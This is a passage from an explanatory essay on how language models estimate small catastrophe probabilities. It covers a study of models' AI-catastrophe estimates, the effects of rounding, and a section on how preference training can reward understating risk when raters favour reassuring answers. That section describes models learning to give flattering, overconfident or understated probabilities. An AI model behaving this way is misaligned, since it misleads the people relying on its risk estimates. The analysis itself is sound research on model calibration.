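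The prompt allowed as many decimal places as the model needed, so the format didn't inflate these answers. They show that models don't automatically round the probability of a catastrophe down to zero. But 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat published opinion. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a dam whose risk it had to work out itself.

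More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates. About half of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same prompt.

Kauk used a single wording, so the narrow range doesn't show that the estimates would stay the same if the question were rephrased. Models also had to name the most likely cause, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI. They did not have to give each cause a probability, so nobody can check whether those probabilities add up to the overall estimate. Yang and colleagues found that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly on market questions, but very small risks are a harder test because of rounding. If a dam can fail in ten separate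 ways, each with a 0.01% chance, the total risk is about 0.1%. A model that rounds each chance up to 1% implies a total of about 10%, and one that rounds each down to 0 implies no risk at all.

### Training on human preferences

Human preferences are a plausible source of the outside incentive in the earlier example with b. Raters usually choose between two responses, and the developer fits a reward so that the log odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference between their rewards. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 0.1%, but raters choose an answer of 0.01% over the honest one in 55 of 100 comparisons because it sounds more reassuring. The reward for the 0.01% answer is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

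That slight preference is about 250,000 times the expected loss from the same understatement under the quadratic rule, and about 140 times the expected loss under the log rule. If the developer trains only on the preference reward, with a KL penalty of 0.1, the odds of the reassuring answer rise by a factor of e² (about 7). A model that gave the honest answer 80% of the time and the reassuring one otherwise would end up giving the honest answer about 35% of the time.

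These figures are invented, and the evidence on real raters is indirect. Petridis and colleagues cite a finding that people overestimate the accuracy of language models and trust longer explanations more, whether or not they are more accurate. Raters who do the same would reward confident answers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite another study in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. This would be consistent with models having learned to avoid alarming people. Nel suggests that human feedback encourages overconfidence, but didn't compare models before and after training on that feedback.

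### Several rewards, one answer

If a commercial model states 0 for a one-in-a-thousand risk, the cause could be the scoring rule, a floor, the answer format, group normalisation, raters who preferred reassurance, or a habit learned from the original training text. An answer of 1% would have just as many possible causes.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the models also differ in their data, size and other rewards. To attribute any of these patterns to a scoring rule, a developer would have to disclose the reward, train a second copy of the model with only the rule changed, and test both copies on events whose small probabilities are known.
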